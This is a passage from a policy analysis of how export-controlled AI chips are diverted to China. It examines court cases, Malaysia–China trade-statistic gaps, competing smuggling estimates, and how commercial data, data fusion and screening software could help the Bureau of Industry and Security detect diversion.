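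Detection rates are unknown, but American cases probably overrepresent schemes that run partly through the United States. Federal agents arrested Liaw, Sun, Gong and Yuan in the United States, while Chang and Shao remain out of reach. If a group based in Malaysia buys servers built in Taiwan and sends them to China, American agents may have nobody to arrest and no AES filing to find.

Criminal law also affects which cases are in the sample. Prosecutors have to show that a defendant broke the rules willfully, and forged papers are good evidence of that. An exporter who carelessly left out the ECCN might receive a warning or a civil penalty, or might never be noticed. This helps explain why the indictments describe many false statements but no accidental omissions, and the lack of such cases does not show that omissions are harmless.

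It is also unclear how often shipment records start an investigation. The Singapore authorities disclosed that a tip prompted theirs, but the Justice Department did not say in its announcements what prompted the Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases. Either could have started with an analyst searching AES filings. Agencies have good reasons to protect informants and search methods, but BIS could publish yearly counts of its chip investigations by type of lead without revealing either.

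The dollar figures above total about $3.4 billion. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would be roughly 89,000 chips, even if every server in every case had gone to China. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, about five times as many.

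## Can public trade statistics reveal diverted chips?

Unlike court cases, customs statistics cover every declared shipment, including those no one has investigated. Most governments publish the totals, so an analyst can check whether two countries' figures agree without access to individual declarations.

Economists call this comparison *mirror statistics*. It has five steps:

1. Choose two countries, a type of goods and a period.
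2. Look up what the first country recorded as exports to the second, and what the second recorded as imports from the first.
3. Allow for known differences in how the two countries count.
4. Subtract one figure from the other.
5. Work out which trader had a reason to lie, and check whether the gap is wider where the reason was stronger.

Without the fifth step, a gap may only reflect poor record-keeping. The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei focused on that step in a well-known 2004 study of goods missing from China's import records. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. More goods were missing where Chinese taxes were higher, and each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 percent more evasion. Clerical errors would not follow tax rates so closely. The gap was smaller when similar products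 also carried high taxes, which suggests that some importers had been relabeling goods as similar products with lower taxes.

A reseller of AI chips in a third country has reason to hide an export to China, but the Chinese buyer has much less reason to hide the import, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Diverted chips should therefore appear in China's import records but not in the third country's export records.

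### The Malaysian gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found such a pattern in September 2026. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz calls the $3.2 billion gap "consistent with" smuggling, which is a weaker claim than saying that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips.

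Trade statistics count a chip inside another product as part of that product. AEI, a Washington think tank, estimates that around 10 percent of the world's chips enter the United States inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other goods. It therefore makes sense to look for AI chips in server totals, but those totals also include ordinary office machines.

Earlier analyses used only one side of the trade. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relayed figures showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia had risen 366 percent in a year, to $1.87 billion in March 2025. TrendForce gave $2.4 billion for the same month, also from Taiwan's trade agency. These figures show that servers and chips arrived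 in Malaysia, which was building data centers quickly, but not whether any were shipped onward. A comparison with China's import records can begin to show that.

False customs declarations can hide chip exports from trade statistics. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 they seized 30 more, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials believe one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts. If the servers had got through, Malaysia's statistics would have recorded them as parts or not recorded them at all.

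The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, a plausible price for machines full of AI chips. About 260 shipments the size of October's would fill a gap of $3.2 billion. That is two to three a week for two years, which a busy cargo airport could handle easily. But both seizures came after the period that Juniewicz studied, and the officials did not say which country the servers were going to.

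### Could the gap be innocent?

Freight costs explain almost none of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries leave them out, so the importer's figure should be a little higher. Adding 10 percent to Malaysia's $0.6 billion would account for only $60 million. Timing also explains little. Some goods leave in December and arrive in January, but China's server imports from Malaysia averaged about $160 million a month, so a full month's delay at that rate would explain only about 5 percent of the gap.

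Country of origin is a much more serious problem. Most countries, including China, publish imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination the exporter knew of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, whose trade statistics are separate from China's, while China records an import from Malaysia. The server's whole value then appears as a gap between China's recorded imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports to China, even though everyone reported honestly.

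Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the state of Johor in 2023. Super Micro's new capacity there began shipping by the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

The two countries' records also differ for trade as a whole. In 2023, China recorded roughly $100 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only a little over $40 billion of exports to China. If servers followed the same ratio, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would correspond to about $1.5 billion in China's records, leaving $2.3 billion unexplained. The ratio may well be higher for electronics alone, because they often pass through Hong Kong and Singapore, and a higher ratio would leave less unexplained.

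Recording imports by country of origin can also hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan. The American-built servers in the Super Micro case should appear as imports from the United States, whichever country they passed through. Unless the Chinese importers gave Malaysia as the origin of such servers, the $3.2 billion excludes them, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for smuggling through Malaysia.

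Exports to Hong Kong are also hard to interpret, because the goods may not end up in mainland China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers from Hong Kong warehouses, including one that says it gets them from Malaysia. An analyst who combined Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and mainland China would count those chips as Chinese imports.

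Export and import records can disagree because goods were misclassified, either honestly or to hide smuggling. AI hardware can fall under four six-digit tariff codes, and an exporter may honestly record a half-assembled machine as a computer part while the importer honestly records it as a server. A smuggler who declares servers as components produces the same mismatch. Comparing each side's total across all four codes would show how much of the gap comes from classification, but not whether any misclassification was deliberate.

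Some of the servers may also have been legal to export to China. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the U.S. controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a license for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Less than a fifth of those chips, built into servers in Malaysia, would account for the gap in value. This would explain why China's figure is high but not why Malaysia's is low, unless most of the servers went through Hong Kong or Singapore.

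Public figures could test several of these explanations.

| Innocent explanation | Figures to check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-made servers sold through a third place | Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore, and their re-exports to China | Re-exports large enough to fill the gap |
| Different tariff codes at each end | All four AI hardware codes, added together | A much smaller gap |
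| Ordinary servers | Value per server in China's figures | Prices in the thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars |
| Lawful H20 servers | China's imports month by month | A steep fall after April 2025 |
| General disagreement between the two countries | The same comparison for other electronics | A similar ratio for goods nobody needs to smuggle |

Analysts could adapt Fisman and Wei's test too, using Malaysia's permit for AI chips, which took effect in July 2025. Before then, a reseller had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs, though it still had reason to hide the sale from the United States. If false declarations to avoid the permit cause the gap, it should widen after that month. Analysts could also compare Malaysia with countries that have no such permit.

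Smuggling probably accounts for part of the $3.2 billion, because the gap is much larger than usual for these two countries and there is separate evidence for the route. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reports that Greg Lui, the Californian arrested in the $300 million case, is accused of using false paperwork to send the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. But smuggling could explain the whole gap only if lawful sales through third places were close to zero, which is hard to believe with server factories operating in Johor.

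### Estimates built from sellers and court cases

Other researchers have estimated the number of diverted chips without using trade statistics. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated a total of about 140,000 for 2024 in work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They relied mainly on reporting by journalists who had interviewed Chinese sellers and seen contracts. One broker had reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

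Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. That implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though they call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, or the same chips as another seller.

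The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI, which borrowed this method, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, and their product is about 118,000 chips, close to the published median. The final range is so wide because multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

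The estimate also changes as news reports appear. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median forecast for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. Their later median, published after much more reporting had appeared, was 11 times as high.

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate combines this seller model with a second one that starts from alleged diversions. The allegations come from indictments and news reports and cover about 157,000 chips, including about 80,000 from the Super Micro case and another 50,000 from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips the company had reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia had cataloged at its sites. Because the missing chips may not have gone to China, Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that did.

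The researchers then adjust the alleged amounts down for errors and up for undetected smuggling. They assume that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 percent. No one has measured this rate for AI chips, and Epoch AI based its figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A 10 percent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate. Jacob Feldgoise also told Tavenner that we see only a small part of chip smuggling, which he compared to the tip of an iceberg.

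### Why the totals differ

Some of these figures count chips and others count computing power, usually in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. In Epoch AI's list of cases, an older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e and a newer B200 as about 2.5. A smuggler who switches from A100s to B200s can therefore move far more computing power with fewer chips.

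The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compares them. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS model to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
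| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

(The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the two-year ones, because the possible values stretch much further above the median than below it.)

Tavenner cites "one estimate" of more than 450,000 chips without naming its source. This is most likely Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000, which covers the same two years and also counts chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is closer to 450,000, but it is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than chips.

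The two-year totals differ by about 23 percent in chips and 47 percent in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models. For 2024, it assumed that about 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67 percent. For 2025, it assumed that about half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting support a large share of Blackwells, so Epoch AI's assumption looks better for 2025.

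The agreement between these totals is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its seller model from CNAS. All three depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations, so an error in how reporters counted Chinese sellers would push the estimates in the same direction.

Epoch AI's range is probably also too narrow. Its diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e, and its seller model gives 700,000. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two to get a combined median of about 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range, because errors in one model partly cancel errors in the other. But several cases appear in the evidence for both models, so their errors may often be in the same direction.

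Trade statistics are useful here because they come from different records. Suppose the whole $3.2 billion Malaysian gap consisted of smuggled AI servers. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that sum would buy about 85,000 chips. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, it would buy about 100,000. Either number is around a fifth of Epoch AI's two-year total, which is a believable share for one route. This is only a rough check of scale, because if half the gap were lawful, the share would fall to a tenth, which is also believable.

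### Nvidia's and Malaysia's objections

Court cases have contradicted Nvidia's earlier claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Epoch AI infers from Alan Hao Hsu's plea deal that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. Jensen Huang has since told the Senate why diversion is hard to control, which is different from denying that it happens. Nvidia could still fairly object that a national total for servers does not show how many contained its chips.

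According to the technology site Wccftech, a Malaysian minister made a similar objection, saying there was no evidence that the country had sold chips on to China. The site added that technology companies had reportedly committed up to $25 billion to data centers in Malaysia, so the country needed many chips itself. That demand could explain rising imports, but it does not explain why China counted billions of dollars' worth of servers that Malaysia did not count as exports to China.

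Malaysia's government has also moved away from simple denial. In March 2025, the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship", according to Fortune (2025). The permit requirement followed in July, and the airport seizures a year later. Because officers opened the crates, the seizures are better evidence against the minister's claim than any trade statistic.

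### From a route to a suspect

Officials can use gaps in trade statistics to decide where to investigate. BIS has few officers abroad, and a large, persistent difference between China's server imports and one country's exports is a reason to post another officer in that country. The same figures can show whether smugglers change routes. If the Malaysian gap closes after the license requirement of November 2026 while a similar one opens for Vietnam or India, the smuggling has probably moved. Analysts can also use customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that does this and puts about 10 percent of the computing power installed since 2022 in China, including chips made there. Smuggling would make such estimates less accurate if chips were still counted in Malaysia after they had left.

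The figures are accurate only if Chinese importers declare their goods correctly. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, and a buyer who fears trouble with the Chinese authorities may start to mislabel servers too. The gap would then shrink even if just as many chips were arriving.

Public totals also contain no company names, invoices or serial numbers, so investigators need individual records to identify suspects behind the $3.2 billion gap. Malaysia's customs service could list the firms that imported AI servers and ask each one to produce the servers or prove it sold them lawfully. Researchers can do some of this work with shipment-level data, but on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China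 between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, equal to 0.4 percent of the Malaysian gap.

Country-level evidence also tends to lead to measures against the whole country. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers as the industry waited for new U.S. controls. Most of those projects may have had nothing to do with smuggling, but lenders cannot use a national total to identify the ones that did.

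## What can commercial datasets and data fusion add?

National trade totals contain no company names, but commercial vendors sell records that do. Investigators can collect others from company registers, shopping sites and government notices. Each source covers only part of a chip's journey, and much of their value therefore comes from *data fusion*, which means linking records from different sources that describe the same firm, shipment or item.

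| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment-level customs records | Sender, receiver, goods, value and date | Countries that keep the records secret, sales within a country, falsely described goods |
| Company registers and ownership data | Directors, shareholders, addresses | Nominee owners, firms registered last month |
| Online sales listings | Chip model, price, sometimes stock | The seller's supplier, and whether the stock exists |
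| Procurement notices | Public buyer, supplier, contract value | Private buyers, chips the notice does not name |
| Chip teardowns | Which factory made the silicon in a product | Who bought and shipped it |

### Customs records

Customs records for individual shipments come closest to an AES filing. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identifies six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. In one case, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent lots of 8 and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. The investigators also found that an electronics trade association linked the Vietnamese firm to the website of a Chinese company, Etron Global. A shared website is decent evidence that the two firms are connected, but it does not prove that the chips reached Etron Global.

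A search of these records can miss a shipment if its description is vague. Information World Watch's *Underground Network* (2024) reproduces a Wall Street Journal investigation that found customs filings for deliveries of 20 and 40 Nvidia GPUs to a merchant in Shenzhen. The merchant told the Journal that the chips were A100s, but the filings did not give the model, so a search for "A100" would have missed both deliveries.

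Coverage also depends on which governments release their records. C4ADS relied on Southeast Asian trade data to find its 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Sayari (2022), a Washington data vendor, advertises ownership and customs data from more than 200 jurisdictions. Because that figure combines the two types of data, it doesn't tell a buyer whether Taiwan, Singapore or Hong Kong releases shipment records. Anyone buying data to track AI chips should ask about those three jurisdictions first.

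A customs record from either the exporting or the importing country can be enough to trace a shipment. All Eyes on Wagner used trade data to trace Vietnam's A100s back through Taiwan to Nvidia's Singapore branch. But if neither Singapore nor Hong Kong released its records, no vendor could sell a customs record of a shipment between them.

### Ownership data

Sellers now have a stronger legal reason to look up who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership by parties in Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes China. A broader measure, the Affiliates Rule, would extend restrictions on companies on U.S. restricted-party lists to firms in which they own at least half. BIS published the Affiliates Rule and then paused it, according to Miller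 & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Commercial platforms can automatically compare a customer's shareholders and directors with government lists. Avellar and Grunewald recommend them for high-risk sales but warn that a platform with incomplete or outdated data may miss a well-hidden owner. They suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit the platforms.

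New companies are particularly hard to screen because databases contain little about them. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* describes how Sugon, a Chinese company under U.S. restrictions, formed another firm, Nettrix, to get Nvidia chips. Former U.S. officials interviewed for *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while exposing one may take years. A company's age can be a warning sign, as when a three-week-old firm orders $3 million worth of servers, but many honest data-center companies are new too.

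Even a large importer's ownership can remain unclear. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, the Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. This finding is a good reason to ask Megaspeed for more documents, but it is not enough to prove a violation.

### Listings and procurement notices

Online listings can help start a trace, though they are a poor way to count chips. The Journal found distributors advertising on Alibaba's Taobao and Idle Fish sites and in industry chat groups. Many also had physical shops in cities such as Shenzhen and Beijing. An investigator could buy one card, read its serial number and ask the manufacturer who first bought it.

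Procurement notices identify the end buyer. For a New York Times investigation, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and found buyers on the U.S. Entity List. C4ADS later found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, and the buyers obtained them through companies without the usual credentials.

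Some notices also describe the intended use. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a facial-recognition server that Minzu University of China ordered for a "smart classroom" project. Another university in the fact sheet had supplied a marine design institute belonging to a state-owned defense shipbuilder. Connecting that buyer to the military required other records in addition to the notice of its purchase.

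These notices cover only a tiny part of the trade. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 works out to about 140,000 in six months, and the 56 chips C4ADS counted are 0.04 percent of that. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Private companies may buy far more chips than universities do, and they do not have to publish their orders.

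### Teardowns and the Sophgo case

In a teardown, engineers open a product, photograph the *die* (the piece of silicon at the center of a chip) and compare it with known designs and manufacturing methods. This can reveal which factory made the die, even if the label on the package is false.

A teardown exposed the largest known case of a Chinese company obtaining chips from a foreign foundry through another firm. Huawei had arranged to get millions of TSMC-made dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to a letter in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), which cites Reuters, a commercial teardown firm found the TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei product and alerted TSMC, which told BIS.

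Better shipping records alone might not have exposed the scheme, because TSMC's files could correctly list Sophgo as the customer and the dies were plausible products for a chip designer to order. The finished Huawei product connected the dies to Huawei. But engineers can open a product only after its dies have left the foundry, so teardowns are better at stopping further orders than at preventing the first ones.

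Teardowns are less useful for smuggled H100s, whose designer and foundry are already known. Investigators trying to find the reseller that diverted one would usually learn more from the board's serial number than from the silicon.

### How data fusion works

Suppose a Texas company files an export of ten units of "computer parts" to Bright Harbour Technology Sdn Bhd, an invented company in Malaysia. (*Sdn Bhd* marks a private limited company.) The filing gives a weight of 1,300 kilograms, a value of $3 million and the classification EAR99. Software could process it in six steps:

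1. Clean the names and addresses. The software recognizes "BRIGHT HARBOR TECH SDN. BHD." as a likely variant of the same name and splits each address into street, city and postcode. Chinese companies need extra care because one name can have several English spellings.
2. Decide which records concern the same firm, a task called *entity resolution*. A Malaysian customs record with the same company registration number shows that Bright Harbour recently sent servers to Hong Kong.
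3. Link the firm to others. The company register names a director who uses the same phone number as a server reseller in Shenzhen.
4. Infer the likely ECCN. The units cost $300,000 and weigh 130 kilograms each, which fits AI servers much better than loose computer parts. The likely code is 4A090.
5. Score the shipment. The doubtful classification, the onward shipment and the link to Shenzhen each raise the score.
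6. Pass it to an analyst, who checks the underlying records and asks the exporter for an invoice.

CSIS gives a similar example: a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that shares a phone number with a company that supplies engines to the Russian military. It also proposes linking U.S. exports to probable re-exports from third countries. This could fill part of the gap in AES data, but only for countries whose customs records BIS can get.

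Entity resolution largely consists of estimating the odds that two records concern the same firm. Suppose those odds are one in a million for two randomly chosen records, and that phone numbers match in 90 percent of pairs from the same firm but only 1 in 10,000 pairs from different firms. A matching phone number then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000, which raises them to about 1 in 110. If a matching address multiplies them by another 800, they become about 7 to 1, a probability of 88 percent.

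The address is much weaker evidence if it belongs to an agent that registers thousands of companies from one office. If the address match multiplies the odds by only 16, the probability falls to about 13 percent. Even that may be too high, because the agent may also let clients use its phone number. The address and phone matches would then have the same cause, and multiplying the odds separately for each would count the same evidence twice.

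Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a proposal for software that would score shipments using each port's history of evasion, read scanned documents and analyze how freight forwarders behave. But CSIS found that vendors tend to use their software to flag suspicious activity and let government officials decide whether it amounts to evasion.

Outside researchers can do most of these steps, but they cannot start from an AES filing because the filings are confidential. BIS can load purchased data into its own systems and compare it with the filings without sharing them with the vendor.

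### Can software supply a missing ECCN?

Price and weight are crude clues, so a language model that can read product documents and the control list might do better. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It gave the model example items and a tool for looking up federal regulations, then examined the answers for patterns.

The model classified one item by combining the control list with definitions from another part of the EAR. It recognized an Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerator board from a picture alone. It also identified a controlled chip-making machine by its product name, even though a researcher had mistyped it, and converted units correctly.

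The questions may have been too easy. In one answer, the model noted that the figures in the description matched an ECCN's thresholds. A real data sheet would mix such figures with many irrelevant ones. IAPS calls the results promising but preliminary. The brief gives no accuracy rate, so it doesn't show how the model would compare with a licensing officer. IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot and that future tests use realistic documents, rare items and models from several companies.

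IAPS sets a high standard for the model because a wrong classification can lead to a wrong licensing decision. It argues that checking the model's answer takes a person as much work as classifying the item from scratch, so the model saves labor only if it is at least as reliable as an officer.

That standard is too strict for screening export filings. A screening model only has to move suspicious filings up the list for an analyst to review, so wrongly flagging an ordinary server wastes only some of the analyst's time. The larger problem is that a filing contains much less information than a data sheet. A model that can identify a board from a photograph can't do much with the words "computer parts", a price and a weight. It would be more useful once BIS had the invoice and the manufacturer's part number, or if exporters had to submit those from the start.

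### How many alarms would be real?

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose exporters make 1,000,000 shipments in a year, 200 are diverted, and a screen catches 90 percent of the diverted shipments but wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones.

- Diverted shipments flagged: 200 × 0.90 = 180
- Lawful shipments flagged: 999,800 × 0.01 = 9,998

The screen flags 10,178 shipments, of which about one in 57 is diverted. At its 2025 rate of 1,840 end-use checks a year, BIS would need about five and a half years to inspect them all.

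Suppose BIS then checks the flagged shipments against a second, independent source. That source confirms 80 percent of the real diversions among them and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the false alarms. This leaves 144 diverted shipments and about 200 lawful ones, so 42 percent of the remaining alarms are real. BIS could inspect all 344 with less than a fifth of its yearly checks. But the two screens together miss 56 diverted shipments, compared with 20 for the first screen alone.

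The improvement depends heavily on the two sources being independent. If both take addresses from the same outdated company register, a lawful buyer wrongly listed at a smuggler's address will fail both tests. In the table, the second source is assumed to repeat every false alarm caused by such a shared error, but only 2 percent of the others.

| Share of false alarms caused by a shared error | Diverted shipments left | Lawful shipments left | Share of alarms that are real |
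|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 200 | 42% |
| 10 percent | 144 | 1,180 | 11% |
| 50 percent | 144 | 5,099 | 2.7% |
| All | 144 | 9,998 | 1.4% |

If a shared error causes one in ten false alarms, the success rate falls by almost three-quarters. If it causes all of them, adding the second source makes the results worse, because it removes 36 real diversions and no false alarms.

Buying more databases does not always add much evidence, because two vendors may sell the same government register in different formats. Combining a customs record with a bank payment record provides better evidence, since different organizations create them for different purposes.

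### The case for better tools

CSIS made the most detailed case in 2022, after more than 50 interviews. Interviewees said BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. The main trade database held tens of billions of records, but parts of the system kept crashing, so the same search could return different results.

CSIS said Congress should spend an extra $25 million a year for five years on data, software, analysts and training. It claimed that relatively modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive. One interviewee said that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time finding data and 20 percent analyzing it. Reversing those shares would give them four times as much time for analysis. To reach CSIS's range, the software would also have to make the analysis 1.25 to 2.5 times as fast. That is possible, but CSIS does not show how it arrived at that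 range, and its report predates most of BIS's recent purchases.

Software that translates Chinese company registers and procurement notices could let many more analysts search them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* (2024) cites a House committee's finding that BIS had only one in-house Mandarin speaker in 2023, and later two. A Mandarin speaker would still need to check important matches.

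Maxwell Roberts took up the argument in two 2026 essays for *The Substrate*, *BIS Is Getting More Funding—Here's How to Spend It* (January) and *BIS Should Build a Lean, Mean, Data-Driven Enforcement Machine* (February). Avellar and Grunewald cite both when they describe BIS's limited resources.

Senator Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked BIS in a letter on May 6, 2026, what commercial tools it was using, what it planned to buy and who was in charge of modernizing its data. He used the Sophgo case to argue that BIS should consider contracts with teardown firms. This is sensible because a teardown gives BIS physical evidence that it cannot get from company records. BIS had already bought a good deal of commercial data when Banks wrote that it lacked access to "key commercial and government data".

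In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025), a former intelligence officer, proposes adding classified information, starting with about ten intelligence staff on loan to BIS. They could help map smuggling routes and expose shell companies. The Treasury Department's financial intelligence could also reveal suspicious payments.

### What BIS has bought

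IAPS's *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis* lists $14.9 million in contracts with nine vendors, dated from August 2018 to January 2026. In June 2026, BIS bought another year of Sayari's ownership data for $1.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 1331L526C0002* (2026). The table combines both sources.

| Vendor | What it supplies | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | Company data | $7.1 million |
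| Palantir | Platform for joining and analyzing data | $4.6 million |
| Sayari | Ownership and trade data | $3.2 million |
| IHS Global | Trade-flow data | $790,000 |
| Bloomberg | Supply-chain data and terminals | $417,000 |
| Thomson Reuters | Public records and court filings | $125,000 |
| Conflict Armament Research | Records of weapons found in conflict zones | $120,000 |
| Kharon | Research on risky companies | $40,000 |
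| WireScreen | One-day trial of Chinese corporate data | $25,000 |

The total of about $16.4 million is roughly two-thirds of what CSIS wanted BIS to spend in one year, although CSIS's figure also covered staff and training. None of the nine vendors is a teardown firm, which supports Banks's narrower complaint.

BIS paid Sayari $80,000 for its first license in 2021 and $1.5 million in September 2024. IAPS interprets the increase as a sign that BIS has shifted from having individual analysts search the data to loading it in bulk, so that software can screen companies automatically.

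Of these purchases, Palantir's platform is the closest to a fusion system because it can match company records and map the links between them. The contract began on October 30, 2024, and was due to end on October 29, 2026. OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award* gives its full value as $9.1 million, about twice what BIS had committed by January 2026. Contract records cannot show how many specialists use the platform or whether it has led to any inspections. The Inspector General's 2026 audit cannot answer these questions either, because the manual searches it described involved checks from before the contract.

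BIS can buy more data through a standing program. The notice for the *Commercial Data Hub Pilot Program* (2024) invited offers from data vendors, and G2Xchange's *Commercial Data Hub Pilot Program* reports that it stays open until December 31, 2026. Sayari was the only bidder for the June contract, which it won through this program. Without a competing bid, BIS had less basis for judging the price or quality of the data.

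### Cost, vendors' claims and privacy

Cost is a fairly weak objection to buying data. A year of Sayari's data costs about as much as five AI servers at $300,000 each, so stopping even one substantial shipment could justify the purchase. The staff who clean the data, maintain the links and investigate the results cost more than the data itself.

Buyers have more reason to distrust sales claims. Sayari's *Government Export Controls* claims that 78 percent of BIS enforcement actions in 2024 involved shell companies in third countries. The company credits both BIS's annual report and its own research, so a reader cannot tell how much of the figure comes from BIS. Accrete AI, which sells the kind of software CSIS recommends, helped fund the CSIS report, though CSIS says the conclusions are its authors' alone.

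Accrete's *How AI Can Improve Export Controls Enforcement* also illustrates how easily software can find links that mean little. It traces business ties between the Dutch machine maker ASML and SMIC, the Chinese chip maker, through firms such as Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys. Large chip companies have many partners in common, so a program that follows enough links can connect almost any of them to a restricted firm. An analyst needs to know what each company sold, when, and whether the sale was legal.

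False matches can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The systems CSIS describes compare birth dates, email addresses and social media accounts as well as company names. A company director who shares a name and birth date with a smuggler could have orders delayed without knowing why. BIS can reduce that risk by recording the source of every link so that analysts can check it and companies can challenge it.

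Chung acknowledges that companies may stop volunteering information to BIS if they think intelligence agencies will use it to study their business. Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence work and having inspectors general or independent reviewers check that they stay separate. These safeguards matter for enforcement as well as privacy, because BIS depends on companies to disclose possible violations.

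### Who would follow up the leads?

Banks have long had a similar problem with alerts. In *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma*, Kellerman reports that the U.S. Treasury's financial crimes agency received 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, or about 12,600 a day, and questions whether anyone can process so many.

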